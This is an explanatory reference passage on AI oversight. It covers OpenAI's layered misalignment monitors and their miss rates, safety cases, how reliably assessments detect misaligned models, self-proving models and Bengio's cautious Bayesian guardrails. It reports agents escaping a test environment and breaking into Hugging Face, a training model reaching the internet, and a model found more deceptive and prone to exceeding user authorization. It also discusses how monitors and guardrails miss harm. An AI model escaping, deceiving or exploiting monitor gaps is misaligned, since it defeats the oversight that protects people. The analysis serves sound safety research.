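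OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

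NDTV Profit's later article *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tunes the system's first layer to catch as many risks as possible and accepts false alarms. A model-based reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. Training runs of the most capable models and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer.

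Layers arranged this way reduce false alarms but miss more harmful actions, because an action reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. Three layers that each catch 95% of what they receive would together catch 0.95³, or about 86%. Backup safeguards differ because any one of them can stop the harm. OpenAI also has these, in the form of sandboxes that limit what a model can reach, so a missed alarm need not lead to harm. A safety case has to treat the monitor's layers as a chain and the separate safeguards as backups, or it will overstate the monitor's recall.

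OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the first layer clears to the reviewer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it does so because it is still evaluating whether the classifiers detect unknown forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Random checks like this are the right kind of evidence, since they don't depend on anyone's idea of what harm looks like. They are also weak when harm is rare. Suppose two of the ten harmful actions get past the first layer. The chance that a 5% sample contains at least one of them is

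1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

If the sample contains no harmful action, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 59 got through, because the chance that a 5% random sample would include none of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. With eight caught and up to 58 missed, the miss rate could be as high as 88%. If the developer repeated the process over 100 million actions, caught 800 harmful ones and still found none in the samples, the upper limit on the miss rate would fall to about 7%. Both limits assume that the reviewer recognizes every harmful action in the samples.

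OpenAI has reported some direct tests of its new monitors. When it replayed the recorded activity from July, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face in the original incident. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured part of the network. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and, according to Business Today, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way.

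These results are encouraging, especially the September one, which was not a replay. But two detections out of two are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitors in response to the July incident, so the replay tested them on a case OpenAI already knew about. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming as other ways to evaluate the monitors.

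The July incident also exposed a gap that recall does not measure, because it began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched these monitors on. If a fifth of harmful actions happen where no monitor is running, the overall miss rate is at least 20% even with a perfect monitor.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That response time would have been fast enough in July, with more than 30 hours to spare, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

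### Safety cases as an aspiration

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

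The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall and a system that can pause a training run automatically. They cover reinforcement learning, not the deployment of finished models. Starting in training partly addresses the complaint that safety cases begin too late. High recall is also the right property to ask for, but it becomes a safety claim only when someone gives a number for it and names the harmful actions it was measured on.

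In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed other parts of the guidelines, including worst-case stress tests, written dissents and approval by senior leaders. He thought full compliance would be a large improvement but doubted it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted developers to count attempted violations as incidents even if a safeguard stopped them. That would help them estimate a miss rate, because successful violations alone give them few harmful actions to work from.

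By November 18, OpenAI listed safety cases, previously an aspiration, among the processes it said it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also concedes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and other security during research. Without a published safety case, outsiders can't tell how much confidence OpenAI places in these safeguards or how it combines them.

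OpenAI's leaders then proposed common standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. If so, a developer has to measure the miss rate again for each new model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. It would base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

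### How reliably an assessment detects misalignment

Behind all these claims is a question that Alexa Pan raised in July 2026: if a model were misaligned, how reliably would the assessments detect it? Let m be the probability, before the assessment, that the model is misaligned. Let d be the chance that the assessment detects a misaligned model, and f the chance that it wrongly fails an aligned one. For a model that passes,

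P(misaligned | pass) = m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

The table uses m = 10% and f = 5%.

| Chance of detecting a misaligned model | Probability that a model which passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the assessment fails aligned and misaligned models equally often, so a pass doesn't change the probability that the model is misaligned. Five independent assessments with a 50% chance of detection would reduce that probability to about 0.5%, but if a misaligned model that passes one passes them all, it stays near 5.5%. A model that recognizes when it is being tested might pass them all, and OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track this.

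OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. This shows that assessments can detect some problems, and it is evidence that d is above zero for these two faults. It doesn't provide an estimate of d, because nobody knows how many faults the same tests missed in this model or in the models that passed.

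As with a red team's success rate, evaluators can measure d only on models they know to be misaligned. They can deliberately train some misaligned models and give them to assessors who don't know which models are misaligned. If the assessors identified all of 20 such models, the chance of a miss could still be 14%, and with m = 10% the probability that a model that passes is misaligned could be as high as 1.6%. Supporting the last row of the table would take about 300 misaligned models, all detected. Models that researchers made misaligned on purpose may also be easier to detect than one that became misaligned without anyone noticing, in which case even 300 detections would make the assessment look more reliable than it is.

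## Two proposals for a guarantee on every single decision

Monitors and assessments limit how often an AI system's errors get through, but when the stakes are high, a single wrong decision can do the damage. Two proposals aim for a guarantee on each decision. In one, a model has to prove every answer to a checking program that rejects wrong answers. In the other, a guardrail calculates a cautious upper bound on the chance of harm before each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

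### Answers that a simple program can check

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, begin with a student who asks a language model an algebra question. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't tell from that score whether this particular answer is right. They propose self-proving models, an idea they first published in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Such a model gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier, a fixed program that people have written and analysed.

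The method relies on interactive proofs, which Goldwasser helped to invent in the 1980s. The verifier receives a question x and an answer y, puts one or more queries to a prover (here the model) and then accepts or rejects the answer. It must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** For every question, an honest prover exists whose replies always lead the verifier to accept the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** For every question and every wrong answer, no prover can get the verifier to accept with a probability above s, the soundness error.

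Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code, so it also holds against a model trained to deceive people, as long as the prover doesn't know the verifier's random queries in advance. Repetition reduces the soundness error. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer half the time, 20 independent runs all accept it about once in a million.

One of their examples is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 212 and 159, which is 53. The proof is the pair of integers 1 and −1, which satisfy 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier checks that this sum equals the claimed answer and that the answer divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be greater than 53.

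An answer of 51 would fail because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 would pass the division test, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no proof could produce 1. The soundness error is zero, and the check takes only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

Conformal prediction cannot give useful coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. Soundness does not have this limit, because the verifier checks the answer itself and does not rely on labelled examples.

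### The average that remains

Soundness is a property of the verifier. Amit and colleagues' requirement for the model is verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from a stated distribution. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so a model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s. Verifiability is an average over questions, so a model can have high verifiability and still fail to prove any answer to one kind of question.

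Earlier research on the same arithmetic shows that average accuracy can hide large differences between inputs. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), a transformer that read numbers in base 420 was 96.8% accurate but correctly predicted only 38 values of the GCD. With base 31, accuracy was 61% regardless of model size. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, so a model could score that well by always answering 1. A sound verifier would reject that answer for every pair with a larger GCD.

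### Training a model to write proofs

Amit and colleagues train self-proving models in two ways. In transcript learning, they collect records of exchanges in which an honest prover convinced the verifier, and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time, because it learns nothing from rejected attempts.

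They prove that transcript learning reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε after

4 × C² × B² × L² / ε²

examples, where C is the largest number of tokens in a proof, B limits the size of the model's parameters, and L limits how strongly its token probabilities respond to changes in them. Halving the permitted failure rate ε therefore takes four times as many examples, and so does doubling the length of the proofs. The theorem assumes that the training problem is concave, meaning that it has no false peaks where training could get stuck. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this, so the formula is a guide to what makes training harder, not a forecast of its cost.

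They trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, and tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proven to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

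The worked steps came from the Euclidean algorithm, the standard method for finding a GCD. The models proved answers for more pairs than the algorithm could finish in the number of steps they had seen, so they did more than copy it. Reinforcement learning was much slower. It started from a model that could prove fewer than half of its answers and took more than a month on one graphics processor.

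The best model proved about 960 of its 1,000 answers, and all of those must be correct. Without proofs, 960 answers with no errors would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. A rejection is much weaker evidence of an error. Of the best model's roughly 40 rejected answers, 14 are wrong. With plain transcript learning, a person would have to review 397 rejected answers to find 12 wrong ones.

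### Tasks that have a verifier

A theorem from 1992 shows that interactive proofs exist for a huge range of problems, namely every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. But the theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, and a developer who wants example proofs has to generate them with limited computing power. Researchers have found interactive proofs with efficient provers for narrower classes, such as problems that a computer can solve fairly quickly with little memory.

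Developers can also choose a solution first and then build a problem to fit it. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such problems may learn the quirks of the construction instead of a general skill. Each of their models also handles only one task, and they leave a general model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work.

Programs that check formal mathematical proofs, such as Lean, are verifiers too. A verifier works only when someone can formally define a right answer, so it can't check most of the answers discussed in this reference. A program can check that a dose calculation is correct, but nobody can write a short program that proves two drugs are safe together, because their safety depends on facts about the human body.

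Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers widely use to train language models, as an implementation of their own training method. This training can make a model right more often, but users get the worst-case guarantee only if a sound verifier also checks each answer in deployment.

Other researchers also train the verifier, which could extend the method to tasks without a handwritten one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts its learned verifiers with the handwritten ones of self-proving models. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses a learned verifier to check reasoning step by step as a model writes it. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. Without a verifier, it solves the problem about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier and 20 tries per step, it succeeds 89% of the time.

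But a verifier learned from sample problems can accept wrong steps, and its error rate is known only for problems like the samples, so soundness also holds only on average. People who check answers have the same weakness, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research on verifying model outputs either uses verification only in training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

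### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

An agent's actions are harder to verify than its arithmetic because their effects depend on the world. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" whose safety proofs would be checked by conventional software, but notes that the proofs rely on a model of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail for cases where nobody knows which model of the world is right.

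They explain it by imagining a committee whose members have different theories, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may outvote the one who is right. But if even the most worried member thinks the risk is low, the true risk must be low too.

Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it using Bayes' rule:

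P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)

The result is each hypothesis's posterior probability. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all hypotheses ranked above it. It then blocks the proposed action if the probability of harm under any remaining hypothesis exceeds a threshold.

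Suppose a software agent is about to run a clean-up script on a hospital's servers, where harm means losing patient records. The script has run ten times under supervision without harm.

| Hypothesis | Chance of harm per run | Prior | Posterior after ten harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: It deletes only temporary files | 0.1% | 60% | 76.7% |
| B: It sometimes deletes records in use | 5% | 30% | 23.2% |
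| C: It often deletes records in use | 40% | 10% | 0.08% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.3%. With α = 0.004, the guardrail drops C, because 0.08% is less than 0.4%, and keeps A and B. The highest remaining risk is 5%. An operator with a 2% threshold would let the script run based on the average but block it based on the cautious estimate of 5%. If B is true, the average understates the risk almost fourfold.

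### Conditions of the guarantees

Bengio and colleagues prove two results. The stronger one allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as it does when an agent's past actions affect what it sees next. For a chosen failure probability δ, if

α < δ × prior of the true hypothesis

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true risk, for any action at any time.

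The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. If the data come from that hypothesis, this number does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Otherwise, the posterior stays above δ times the hypothesis's prior, which is enough to keep the true hypothesis in the set.

In the example, the smallest prior is 10%, so α = 0.004 satisfies the condition for δ = 5% whichever hypothesis is true. The guardrail drops C after the seventh harmless run. If C were true, seven harmless runs in a row would happen 2.8% of the time (0.6⁷), which is within the 5% limit.

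The result for independent data uses a simpler rule. The guardrail finds the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as its risk estimate. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two hypotheses make identical predictions, the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis, so after some number of observations N the rule never understates the risk.

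The theorem doesn't specify how large N is. In the example, the rule switches from C to B after three harmless runs, which would happen 21.6% of the time if C were true. The guardrail would then report a risk of 5% when the real risk was 40%.

Both results limit the probability of harm on each action, not the number of harms. If an agent took 25 actions that each had an independent 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm would be 93%. The failure probability δ applies to the whole history rather than to each decision, so in the 5% of cases where the guarantee fails, the guardrail could be wrong about one decision or a long series of them.

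### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like the arms of a slot machine. There were ten arms, each with a random set of up to ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. If a reward went above a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent's preference for high rewards therefore led it towards the most dangerous arms. An episode lasted up to 25 choices, and the researchers tested each guardrail on 10,000 episodes.

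For comparison, one guardrail had access to the hidden list. It allowed almost no explosions with a strict threshold but many with a threshold of 10%, because the permitted risks added up over the episode.

The cautious guardrail's behavior depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it kept many hypotheses and blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes earning more reward with fewer explosions and sometimes less reward with more explosions. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the cautious guardrail with a low α, although the data in this experiment were not independent.

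The hidden list had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms, all equally likely at the start. To guarantee the bound with δ = 5%, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. The proven setting is therefore at the end of the range where the guardrail was safest but least useful.

The guardrail's average results also obscured errors. At larger values of α, the cautious estimate across all actions was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem required, but it was usually too low when the true risk was 50%. The good overall figure came from the less dangerous actions.

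### A true hypothesis missing from the list

The guarantees fail if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who considers only two biased coins, say one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the observer is 98% sure of the 60% coin. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. Over many tosses, the observer keeps switching between being almost certain of one wrong hypothesis and almost certain of the other. If heads meant harm, the guardrail would at times keep only the 40% hypothesis and understate the true risk of 50%.

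They reply that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But "closest" here means predicting the observations best overall, and a hypothesis can do that while missing a rare danger. Uber's software predicted most road users adequately but had no hypothesis for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, instead of a complete and correct model of the world.

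A longer list of hypotheses reduces this danger but makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose a fourth hypothesis is that the clean-up script is harmless under supervision but erases everything when the agent runs it alone. Supervised runs can't provide evidence against this hypothesis. If its prior is 0.4% or more, the guardrail with α = 0.004 will block the agent from running the script alone, however many supervised runs succeed. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

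### Estimating the posterior and defining harm

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over all the hypotheses that matter for a real agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate them, and cite progress on smaller problems of this kind. They acknowledge that finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. An agent that searches for high rewards might also find the actions whose risk the network underestimates. They list correcting for such errors as another open problem.

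*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts instead of acting, and describes a related weakness. If an action depends on a premise that the system considers practically impossible, the chance of harm given that premise is undefined. The paper suggests that the guardrail also reject requests whose premises have a probability below a small threshold.

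The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues don't require developers to write a complete safety rule, but their method needs data that contain information about harm, and they leave how to produce these data to future work. If a rule in ordinary language is ambiguous, the guardrail can treat its possible meanings as separate hypotheses. For example, a hospital's rule against deleting important records might or might not cover backups. As long as both readings remain plausible, the guardrail uses whichever gives the higher risk.

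Records of harm can also be wrong. One hypothesis might predict when patient records are lost, and another when the log reports a loss. They agree as long as the log works, so if α is small enough, both probably stay in the set until the log first fails. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### Mentors and disinterested predictors

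*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops the idea of a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI system. In the paper's mathematical model, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from new schemes and a lot to lose. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. If L = 100, this happens when the agent sees a 2% chance of lasting disaster, even if every other outcome gives the maximum reward.

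The mentor also takes over at random times, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000, so that the agent can learn from the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent acting on its own never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. A person can run the clean-up script when the agent won't, which avoids the deadlock. But the proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that the mentors are safe, and the model's ideal agent can't be computed exactly.

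Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether the guardrail itself could become dangerous. They want to train a Predictor to estimate Bayesian posteriors without rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. The guardrail withholds an output if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far above those from abstaining. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and prove that training is unlikely to produce one if such Predictors are rare to begin with and training does not favour them.

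They haven't built the system, and they specify only the requirements for a key stage that separates what people claim from what is true. Their guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, because it measures harm against the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth. For the clean-up script, a perfect Predictor would report the average risk of 1.3%, even if B were true and the real risk were 5%.
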